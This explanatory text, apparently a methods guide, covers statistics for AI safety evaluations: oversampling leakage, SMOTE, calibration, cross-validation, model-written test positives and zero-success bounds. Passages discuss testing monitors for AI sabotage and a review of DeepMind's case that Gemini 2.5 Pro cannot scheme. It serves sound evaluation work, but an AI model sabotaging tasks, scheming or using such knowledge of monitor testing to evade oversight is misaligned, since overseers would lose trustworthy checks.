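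All eleven rebuilt methods had an ROC area between 0.47 and 0.62 when Vandewiele and colleagues oversampled after splitting the data. The rebuilt methods may differ from the originals in details the studies left out, but Vandewiele and colleagues could get close to the published scores only by oversampling before the split.

Correct oversampling raised the ROC area of every method by about 2 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that it helps, since all eleven methods used the same 38 positives. On a dataset of this size, the ROC area of a classifier that ranks cases at random would have a standard error of about 5 points.

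Readers can sometimes spot leakage from the published numbers alone. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) discusses the same preterm-birth studies. With 38 real positives, a single miss lowers the true-positive rate to 97.4%, so a study that tests each recording once can't honestly report 99%. (It could if it averaged the rate over parts of the data with very unequal numbers of positives, so a reader who doesn't know how a study divided its data has to check every possible division.)

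Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it is still a common mistake. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of papers that apply existing resampling methods to a practical problem. AI models coded the papers, with repeat coding and spot checks by the authors. Of the 110 papers that could be assessed in full, 46 had resampled before splitting, 41 reported resampling only the training data, and 23 didn't specify. After weighting by publication period, the researchers estimate that 37% of such papers make this mistake (95% interval 26% to 48%), with no clear decline over time. They also found 46 papers that reported results on resampled test data, where precision can look far better than it would in use.

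### How SMOTE makes new positives

SMOTE treats each case as a point whose coordinates are its numerical features. To make one new positive, it does the following:

1. Pick a real positive x at random.
2. Find the five other positives nearest to x, and pick one of them, y, at random.
3. Pick a random number w between 0 and 1.
4. Create a new case at x + w(y − x), on the line between x and y, and label it positive.

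Suppose one harmful transcript has 10 messages and mentions 4 chemicals, and its chosen neighbour has 20 messages and mentions 8. With w = 0.5, the new case has 15 messages and mentions 6 chemicals. The new case has no text, so a grader can't read it to check whether it is harmful. A detector that reads text can't process it either, unless the company feeds the numbers directly into a later stage.

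In *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) prove that the distribution of SMOTE points approaches the true distribution of positives as the number of real positives n grows. However, they also prove that each new point gets closer to the real one it started from. With K neighbours and d features, the typical distance between them is proportional to (K/n)^(1/d). With two features, going from 100 positives to 10,000 makes this distance ten times smaller, so SMOTE produces near-copies when there are many positives and few features.

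With 50 features, the same increase in positives shortens the distance by only about 9%, so the new points may be far from any real case. They can still vary less than real positives. If x and y were independent draws from the same distribution, the variance of a point between them would be the variance of a real one multiplied by (1 − w)² + w², a factor that averages two thirds over all values of w. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found that, in high-dimensional data, SMOTE leaves the average of the positives unchanged but reduces their variability.

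Sakho and colleagues also show that SMOTE rarely places points near the edge of the region that positives occupy, and never places one outside the smallest convex shape that contains the original positives. This matters for testing because detectors often miss unusual positives. If a detector separates the classes with a straight line and catches both x and y, it also catches every point between them. SMOTE cases can't reveal a kind of miss that is absent from the original 100 transcripts.

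### Checking whether synthetic positives are valid

Researchers often check a synthetic positive by finding the real case nearest to it. They count it as valid if that case is positive. But the nearest real case is often one of the positives used to generate the synthetic one, so it is positive by construction. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, propose a split check that avoids this. They divide both the positives and the negatives in half, generate synthetic positives from the first half, and look for the nearest real case in the second.

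Of 91 oversampling methods tested on three clinical datasets, the usual check passed 30 on diabetes, 14 on thoracic surgery and 19 on heart disease. The split check passed none on any dataset. The median share of synthetic positives whose nearest real case was negative was 49% for diabetes, 83% for thoracic surgery and 79% for heart disease.

To find out which check was right, Hassanat and colleagues took four datasets with many positives, hid most of them, and ran the oversampling methods on the rest. They compared the synthetic positives with the hidden real cases. The usual check underestimated the share of invalid points in 96% to 99% of comparisons, with an average error of 13 to 59 percentage points depending on the dataset. The split check's average error was 4 to 5 points.

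This is good evidence that the usual check is biased, but it doesn't show that the synthetic cases are unrealistic. Hassanat and colleagues call a point invalid if it lies where negatives outnumber positives at the dataset's prevalence, but real positives often lie in such places too. When they put real positives through the split check, 18% to 84% failed, depending on the dataset, about the same as for the best oversampling methods.

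At the company's prevalence, nearly every realistic harmful transcript could count as invalid. Suppose one kind of request is 100 times as common in harmful transcripts as in harmless ones. With 999 harmless transcripts for every harmful one, about 91% of the transcripts with such a request are harmless, so a real harmful transcript with such a request would count as invalid.

The results also vary between datasets. The thoracic surgery figure is too high because only 35 positives were left for comparison. Hassanat and colleagues put the corrected value for real positives at roughly 30% to 55%. On credit-card fraud, where the classes are easier to separate, 15 of 69 methods passed the split check.

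For a tester, the useful part of the method is withholding some real positives from the generator. The company could generate synthetic positives from 50 of its harmful transcripts, then compare the detector's true-positive rate on the synthetic positives with its rate on the other 50 real transcripts. This would test directly whether the synthetic cases are as hard to catch as real ones. The comparison is rough, since the rate on 50 real transcripts has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of less than about 8 points could easily be chance.

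### What balanced training does to a detector's probabilities

Balancing the training data, as opposed to the test data, also changes the detector itself. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, copying positives or SMOTE, then tested them all at the original prevalence. The ROC area was between 0.79 and 0.80 for all the models, but those trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk of cancer.

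As with precision, the odds that a case is positive equal the odds for a random case, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a factor, which here depends on the case's features. Balanced training data make the odds for a random case 1 to 1, so a model trained on them gives odds that are too high by a factor of (1 − p)/p. To correct them,

true odds = stated odds × p/(1 − p).

If the company trains a detector on balanced data and the detector gives a transcript a 90% probability of being harmful, that probability corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%.

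On a logarithmic scale, the correction subtracts the same constant, log[(1 − p)/p], from every prediction. This constant is about 4.6 at a prevalence of 1% and 2.2 at 10%. In simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found median shifts of at least 4.5 and 2.1, close to the calculated values. Estimating the constant from the original training data almost completely removed the average error.

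However, models trained on SMOTE data also gave probabilities that were too extreme, and subtracting a constant can't fix this because it doesn't change how spread out the predictions are. Hassanat and colleagues prove that adding synthetic positives shifts the log odds by a constant plus a remainder that varies from case to case. The remainder is zero only if the synthetic positives have the same distribution as real ones. On datasets where the classes overlapped, 86% of the models they trained on oversampled data remained worse calibrated than the original model, even after the best possible single adjustment.

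The main argument for balancing is that it helps a model catch more positives. At a threshold of 50%, the ovarian cancer model trained on the original data caught only 31% of malignant tumours. Balancing the data raised this to about 70%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, also raised it to about 70%, with a similar number of false alarms and no change to the model's probabilities.

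Later studies mostly agree. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Balancing had small and inconsistent effects on the ROC area. The pooled estimates showed drops of 0.002 for copying, 0.004 for undersampling and 0.01 for SMOTE, though the drop for undersampling could have been due to chance. Balancing also generally made the predicted probabilities less accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested models built from many decision trees, found that calibration worsened steadily as oversampling increased.

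The strongest contrary result comes from a 2019 benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, which Intharah and colleagues review. SMOTE raised a support vector machine's average ROC area from 0.857 to 0.900, and a decision tree's from 0.812 to 0.881. In Intharah and colleagues' own benchmark of 110 datasets and six kinds of classifier, SMOTE improved the ROC area in only about half of the comparisons. The results may differ because the 2019 benchmark didn't include the strongest kinds of classifier.

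The company should test on real transcripts, whatever it decides about training. It also has to account for prevalence when it checks probabilities on a balanced test set. If a well-calibrated detector gives some transcripts a 0.9% probability of being harmful, about 90% of those with that score in a balanced test set will be harmful. The detector would seem to badly underestimate the risk, although its probabilities are right for real traffic.

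### Cross-validation with few positives

Setting aside some of the 100 harmful transcripts for testing leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation lets the company use all of them for both. The company divides the data into equal parts, called folds. For each fold, it trains a detector on the other folds and tests it on that one, so each transcript is tested exactly once. But each fold may have very few positives, and the result can depend on how the company combines the scores from the folds.

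Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give a real example from classifying news articles, with 15 positives among 1,504 cases.

| Fold | Positives | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

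Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%. Averaging precision and recall first, then computing F1 from the averages, gives 73%. Adding up the counts gives 14 positives caught, 1 missed and 19 false alarms, for an F1 of 28 ÷ (28 + 1 + 19), or 58%. All three scores come from the same outputs. Researchers use all three methods, often without saying which.

Forman and Scholz compared ways of computing F1 in cross-validation by simulating it a million times with classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Adding up the counts from all folds before computing F1 was almost unbiased, while the other methods could be considerably biased when positives were rare. Averaging F1 over folds doesn't remove the small-sample bias that it shares with other ratios.

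A further problem is that precision is undefined in a fold where the classifier flags nothing. In another example from Forman and Scholz, the classifier caught 10 of 16 positives with no false alarms but flagged nothing in one fold. The average F1 is 67% if that fold counts as zero and 89% if it is left out, while F1 computed from the combined counts is 77%. Counting such folds as zero also favours classifiers that raise more false alarms, since they are less likely to flag nothing.

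For the ROC area, Forman and Scholz instead recommend computing a value for each fold and then averaging. Each fold uses a different trained classifier, so a score of 0.7 from one may not be equivalent to 0.7 from another. In one example with 38 positives, averaging over folds gave an area of 92%, while ranking all the cases together gave 80%.

ROC area is undefined for a fold with no positives. If the company had only 15 positives and assigned them to ten folds at random, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one fold had none. Stratified cross-validation spreads the positives as evenly as possible, which prevents this if there are at least as many positives as folds.

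Some researchers repeat cross-validation with new random folds and average the results, which reduces the error due to the choice of folds. But ten repetitions on the company's data would give 1,000 outputs for the same 100 harmful transcripts, and treating them as 1,000 separate positives would again make the standard error far too small.

### Positives written by language models

A company can also ask a language model to write harmful transcripts. This is tempting for safety monitors, which watch what AI models say or do, because there may be few or no known real examples of some of the behaviour they look for, such as deliberate sabotage. Unlike SMOTE cases, these transcripts can be read by graders and processed by the monitor as usual.

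The evidence against SMOTE doesn't directly apply to transcripts written by a language model. Hassanat and colleagues limit their claims to data in tables, and argue that a generator could do better if it added real knowledge that the original sample lacked. A language model may have that knowledge because it learned from far more text than the company's 100 transcripts, and it could describe kinds of harm that the company has never seen. But having broader knowledge doesn't show that its transcripts resemble what real users write or what a misbehaving AI model would do.

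The most useful evidence would come from real positives that the writing model hasn't seen. Suppose the monitor catches 970 of 1,000 synthetic transcripts but 90 of 100 real ones. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points, so the synthetic transcripts are probably easier to catch. The 97% rate has a standard error of about half a point, but that precision applies only to synthetic transcripts. With 20 real positives instead of 100, the company couldn't reliably detect a difference of this size.

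Even if the monitor caught 90% of both groups, it might miss different kinds of harm in each, so the company should also compare the rates by subtype. Matching rates would also show only that the written transcripts resemble harm that somebody has already found.

The way the company builds the test set can also make written positives too easy or too hard:

- If the positives are all written by a model and the negatives are all real, the monitor may be able to tell them apart by style alone. The company should have the same model write harmless transcripts on similar topics and check how often the monitor flags them.
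- Some transcripts that the model intended to be harmful may not be. If 10% of them are harmless, a perfect monitor would seem to have a true-positive rate of 90%. Graders should therefore read them without knowing what the model was asked to write.
- If the company trains the monitor on written transcripts too, variations on one scenario can end up in both the training and the test data. It should divide the scenarios between the two before the model writes anything.

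When no real positives exist, the company can't make the comparison. It can still report how often the monitor catches model-written transcripts of sabotage, along with the model, instructions and scenarios used to produce them. If the monitor misses obvious sabotage in these transcripts, the test has revealed a real weakness. But a high score doesn't establish the monitor's true-positive rate on real sabotage, however many transcripts the model writes.

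## Stating uncertainty with few or no positives

Suppose the company also wants to know whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and the model fails all 100 attempts. The observed success rate is zero, so the usual standard error, √(0 × 1 ÷ 100), is also zero. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, therefore runs from 0% to 0%, as it would after only three failed attempts. The ordinary bootstrap also produces a zero-width interval, as it did earlier for a sample with no false alarms.

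*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the usual confidence intervals failing on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using tools. Some intervals had zero width, and others included scores below 0% or above 100%.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

A better bound is the highest success rate that could plausibly produce such a record. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

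upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 failures, the bound is 2.95%. If the true success rate were higher than that, the model would fail all 100 attempts less than 5% of the time. (This isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.95%, which depends on a prior.)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they haven't yet seen, provided n is above 30.

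| Trials, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The earlier limit of 591 missed transcripts came from the same formula, applied to 500 unflagged transcripts instead of 500 attempts. The bound holds only under the test's conditions, and a low bound doesn't by itself show that a capability is absent.

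Some testers use a two-sided version, which allows half of the error on each side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which at 95% confidence gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Either version is fine if the tester chooses it in advance and states which it is. The lower limit stays at zero in both, however many failures the tester collects.

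### Comparing intervals

When the model has succeeded a few times, testers can choose between several intervals. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact bound to any number of successes. After two successes, its upper limit is the success rate at which two or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the success rate at which two or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

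The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. It calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it has a sensible width even when the observed rate is zero. A Bayesian interval updates a prior distribution for the success rate with the results. With a uniform prior, s successes in n trials give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

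| Method | No successes in 100 | Two successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

The last three methods nearly agree. The first two have upper limits that are too low, and after two successes their intervals still include a rate of zero, which is impossible for a model that has succeeded. After no successes, a rate of zero is still possible, but the Bayesian interval excludes it only because it cuts 2.5% from each end, so a one-sided bound is better in that case.

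For a one-sided safety claim, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is a better choice than the Wilson bound, although Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper–Pearson tends to be wider than necessary. If a model fails all 100 attempts, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on its success rate is 2.6%. But a model with that success rate would fail all 100 attempts about 7% of the time, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow.

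An interval also shows when there is too little data to tell whether a rate is within a limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares Clopper–Pearson intervals with a fixed limit and gives a verdict of kept if the whole interval is within the limit, broken if it is all above, and undetermined otherwise. With a limit of 1%, both records in the table are undetermined. A count of 0 out of 1,000 would give an interval from 0% to 0.37%, which is within the limit.

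### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian bound gives the probability that the rate is below some value, which is what many readers want to know. But when a model has never succeeded, that probability depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior | 95% upper bound before testing | 95% upper bound after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 95% | 2.9% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 99% | 1.9% |
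| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | almost 100% | 0.003% |
| Beta(5, 5), centred on 50% | 75% | 8.2% |
| Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.27% |

Statisticians use priors like the first three when they want to assume little, yet the highest of the three bounds is almost 900 times the lowest. The Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior puts nearly all its weight on rates very close to 0% or 100%, and the failures rule out the rates near 100%. The bound hardly moves with the last prior, because that prior is already equivalent to about ten times as many failures as the test supplied.

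More data usually makes the choice of prior less important, but the first three bounds are about 3/n, 1.9/n and 0.003/n, so their ratios stay the same however many more failures are observed.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that analysts should put what they know into the prior and report the whole resulting distribution. It also warns that cautious upper bounds can make later calculations less cautious. For example, if the company uses the upper bound for an old model as its baseline, a more dangerous new model could look no worse. The argument is good when there is relevant experience, such as results from similar models. For a new capability, the company may have little to base a prior on, so it should also report the exact bound and show how the Bayesian answer changes under other reasonable priors.

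### Recommendations for language-model evaluations

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, because the central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated.

Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in small samples,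 so Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single score, and Bayesian intervals for more complicated cases such as F1.

The two papers are consistent on very large samples with plenty of successes and failures. But for rare events, whether the normal approximation works depends on the expected number of successes, so the number of questions alone is a poor guide. If the true rate is 0.1%, even 1,000 attempts often produce no successes, and the normal interval then has zero width. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues include few rates this low, so they are weak evidence about which interval is best for very rare events.

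Later guidance mostly supports Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations and recommends Wilson intervals for success rates based on 15 to 100 cases. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 cases, and Arawjo's software does not report any statistics below 15. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, adds that the case for Bayesian intervals depends on the analyst being able to specify an appropriate prior.

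*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, proposes models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the sources of variation in scores. These models are useful for benchmarks with mixed results, but a record with no successes has no variation to analyse.

### What counts as one trial

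All these bounds require independent trials, and whether trials are independent depends on the claim. If the company runs one prompt 1,000 times and the model always fails, the upper bound on the success rate for that prompt is 0.3%. The result is almost no evidence about other prompts, because the company has tried only one. Similarly, many prompts from one template are weak evidence about other templates, and many transcripts from one model are weak evidence about other models.

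Repeated runs still help, but the benefit is limited. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question many times reduces the variance of the average score by at most two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

The usual measure of what clustering costs is the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance:

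design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school maths problems made by varying templates. A small language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The estimated ρ was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

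Resampling whole templates, or whole original cases as in the earlier example with copied transcripts, works less well when there are few of them. Qiu found that intervals made by resampling templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never did on coding tasks from a single software repository. Estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval to match brought coverage for the average score back to at least 93%.

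That option matters even more when there are no positives. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlations within clusters, but those standard errors are also zero if every trial fails. The company then needs outside evidence or assumptions about ρ.

Suppose the company has 10,000 transcripts, 2,000 from each of five AI models, and none contains sabotage. If the claim is about those five models in equal proportions, and the transcripts from each are independent, there are 10,000 trials and the bound is 0.03%. For a claim about new models, the company has sampled only five independent units. If each model either always sabotages or never does, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

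Most behaviour is somewhere in between. In the beta-binomial model, which Bowyer and colleagues use for clustered questions, each AI model has its own rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that one model produces no positives in m transcripts is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

For any assumed ρ, raising this to the fifth power and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the average rate among new models.

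| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 476 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% | 45% |

The two methods differ because the design effect describes variance, not the probability of seeing no positives. If ρ is 0.1 and the average rate is low, the beta-binomial model implies that most AI models almost never sabotage their work and a few do so fairly often. A sample of 2,000 transcripts would almost certainly expose one of those few. But the company can't tell from a record without positives which ρ is right, or whether rates follow a beta distribution at all. The 45% bound is the only one in the table that holds however rates vary across models. It still assumes that the five models are a random sample of the models the claim covers,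 which might not be true of five models from one developer.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit when ranking AI models. The models worked through scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions, and most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the remaining uncertainty came from having so few scaffolds.

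Testers should therefore decide which unit to count before they see the results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false detections among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Dividing the same evidence into 54 smaller units would lower the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its verdict on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

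### When to stop testing

The company may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the upper bound is low enough. This doesn't make the bound less reliable as long as the model has never succeeded. The exact bound falls below the true rate p only if the model fails about 3/p times in a row, which has a 5% probability however often the company checks. In a simulation of the rule of three on the blog Decision Science News, testing stopped halfway to the first defect, and almost all the upper bounds were above the true rate.

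Extending a test after a success raises the chance of a false pass. To show that a rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 failures in a row. If the model succeeds before then, the company might extend the test to 473 trials and accept one success, then to 628 trials with two, then to 773 with three. Each of these results has an ordinary 95% upper bound just below 1%. But a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass by the first stage 5.0% of the time, by the second 7.6%, by the third 9.3% and by the fourth 10.7%. Further extensions would keep raising the error rate.

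Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows for continuous checking. The company chooses an unacceptable rate, say 1%, and an acceptable one, say 0.1%, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. After each trial, it updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a rate of 0.1% divided by their probability at 1%:

1. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009.
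2. A success multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1.
3. If the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, the company stops and accepts the model.
4. If it falls to 1/19, the company stops and rejects the model.

A model that never succeeds passes after 326 trials. Each success adds about 255 trials, so a model with one success passes after 581. A model that succeeds twice within the first 185 trials is rejected. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% needs about 415 trials on average, compared with 628 in a fixed-size test with similar error rates.

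Requiring 299 failures in a row would be quicker, but it would reject 26% of models with a rate of 0.1%. The sequential test is also limited. It has no guarantee for rates between the two chosen values, so a model with a rate of 0.5% could easily receive either verdict.

The company must also choose its two rates before testing. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a language model's most common answer has settled, but warns that the error guarantee doesn't hold for this use. A likely reason is that the leading answer is identified from the same data used in the test.

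Other methods give an upper bound that stays valid whatever the stopping rule, but some of them require many trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. Its formula would require about 32,300 trials without a success to show at 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%. Like the sample-size formula discussed earlier, this bound does not use the low variance of rare events.

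Developers often fix each kind of failure when they find it, so the remaining risk is that the next session will produce a new kind. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound this probability with a method that works like repeated betting. To test whether the probability could be as high as u, the developer starts with a notional sum and bets on seeing nothing new. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the sum by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and a new kind of failure shrinks it. If the sum grows large enough, the developer can rule out u.

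With λ = 1 and a target of 20 times the original stake, n sessions with no failures would rule out any u above about 3/n, which matches the rule of three. The actual bound is wider because the method averages over bet sizes and starting times to allow for a probability that falls as testers discover more failures. The developer can check the bound after every session.

### Testing many capabilities

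Suppose the company tests the model for twenty dangerous capabilities and wants to show that each success rate is below 1%. If every true rate is exactly 1% and each test requires the model to fail 299 times in a row, the model will pass about one of the twenty tests by luck on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of claims, so each test is allowed an error rate of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The exact bound becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/n), or about 6/n, and the number of trials per capability rises from 299 to 597. The total for all twenty rises from 5,980 to 11,940. The number of trials per capability increases slowly as the list grows, and a hundred capabilities would need 757 trials each. If the tests are independent, the slightly less strict Šidák correction needs 594 trials each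 for twenty capabilities.

The company needs this correction if it reports which capabilities the model seems to lack, or if it publishes twenty bounds and wants them all to be true at once. It doesn't need the correction if its only claim is that all twenty rates are below 1%, and it makes that claim only when all twenty tests pass. If the claim is false, at least one rate is 1% or higher. The test for that capability passes at most 5% of the time, so the company would make the false claim at most that often.

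The drawback is then false alarms. If every true rate is 0.1%, the model has a 74% chance of passing each test but only about a 0.25% chance of passing all twenty. Even if every true rate is 0.01%, its chance of passing all twenty is only 55%. The company can reduce false alarms by using longer tests that allow a few successes.

Corrections for multiple comparisons also matter when testers compare systems. *PresenceBench* (2026) compared two ways of running language models and found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one and 1 in 72 with the other. The p-value was 0.116 before correction and 0.579 after Holm's correction for the other safety comparisons, so the paper does not claim an effect. For comparisons among many systems, Arawjo recommends methods that are less conservative than Bonferroni, including the Romano–Wolf procedure, which estimates how strongly the comparisons are correlated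 by resampling the data. Resampling won't help if every trial of every capability fails, because identical results contain no information about correlation.

### Why reweighting can't tighten the bound

Reweighting can't replace missing successes, and it can't tighten the bound either. If the model fails all 1,000 trials, giving each failure a weight of ten and entering 10,000 in the formula would reduce the bound from 0.3% to 0.03%, but the model would still have failed only 1,000 times. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, more than three times the new bound, would fail all 1,000 trials 37% of the time.

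Weights that correct the mix of trials usually make the bound higher. Suppose 900 of the trials use easy targets and 100 use hardened ones, while half of all targets in real use are hardened. The 100 failures on hardened targets are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.95% there, even if the rate on easy targets is zero. The bound on the average rate in real use is therefore half of 2.95%, or about 1.5%, which is five times the unweighted figure. (The usual effective sample size for these weights is 360, which would suggest a bound of only 0.8%.)

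The company would lower its upper bound on the success rate by running more trials on hardened targets. If it knew that its test conditions made success, say, ten times as likely as in real use, it could also divide the bound by ten. But it would need other evidence for that factor, because it can't estimate the factor from a test without successes.

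## What a record without successes shows about a capability

Suppose the company's AI model fails all 300 attempts at a cyberattack. The company could offer this record as evidence for any of three claims:

1. The procedure claim: with this test's prompts, tools, effort and grader, the model succeeds in less than 1% of attempts.
2. The use claim: when people use the model in earnest, it succeeds in less than 1% of attempts.
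3. The absence claim: no feasible elicitation would make the model succeed.

The record directly supports the claim about the test procedure, since 300 independent failures put the success rate below 0.99% at 95% confidence. The claim about use needs at least four more premises. The test targets have to resemble those that users will choose, and the testers' elicitation has to be at least as good as the users'. The grader has to recognise successes, and the model has to try as hard in the test as it would in use. Running more trials doesn't establish any of these premises. For example, if the attack needs a tool that the test doesn't provide, the model will fail every trial, however many are run.

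*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it states the elicitation used. By that standard, much of the literature makes claims only about testing configurations.

The absence claim, that the model lacks the capability, is stronger than the use claim, which concerns users' average success rate. If one user in 1,000 knows a technique that always works and everybody else fails, the average success rate is 0.1%, but the model has the capability. The absence claim also covers techniques that nobody has tried, and testers can't draw a random sample of those.

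Google DeepMind has argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it did poorly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that the stealth results moderately confirm that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly confirm that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They judged the situational awareness results the same way.

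### Borrowing positives from another model

A balanced test set needs successes, and the model under test has produced none. The company can take some from a positive control, a model it knows can carry out the attack. Suppose it mixes 100 successful runs by the control with 100 failed runs by the tested model, and the grader flags 95 of the successes and none of the failures. The grader's balanced accuracy is then 97.5%, but that figure would be the same whether the tested model's true success rate was zero or 0.5%.

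The borrowed runs are still useful because the company needs to know its test's sensitivity, s, which is the share of successes in use that the test would bring out and recognise. If the model's success rate in use is p, each trial records a success with probability sp. The 300 failures put sp below about 1%, so p is below about 1% divided by s.

| Sensitivity of the test | Upper bound on the rate in use after 300 failures | Failures needed for a bound of 1% |
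|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 2,995 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

Elicitation and grading both affect sensitivity. If elicitation brings out half of the real successes and the grader recognises 90% of those, the sensitivity is 45% and the bound is 2.2%. The company should therefore put the control through the whole procedure, with the same prompts, tools and time limits as the tested model, rather than only test the grader on finished runs.

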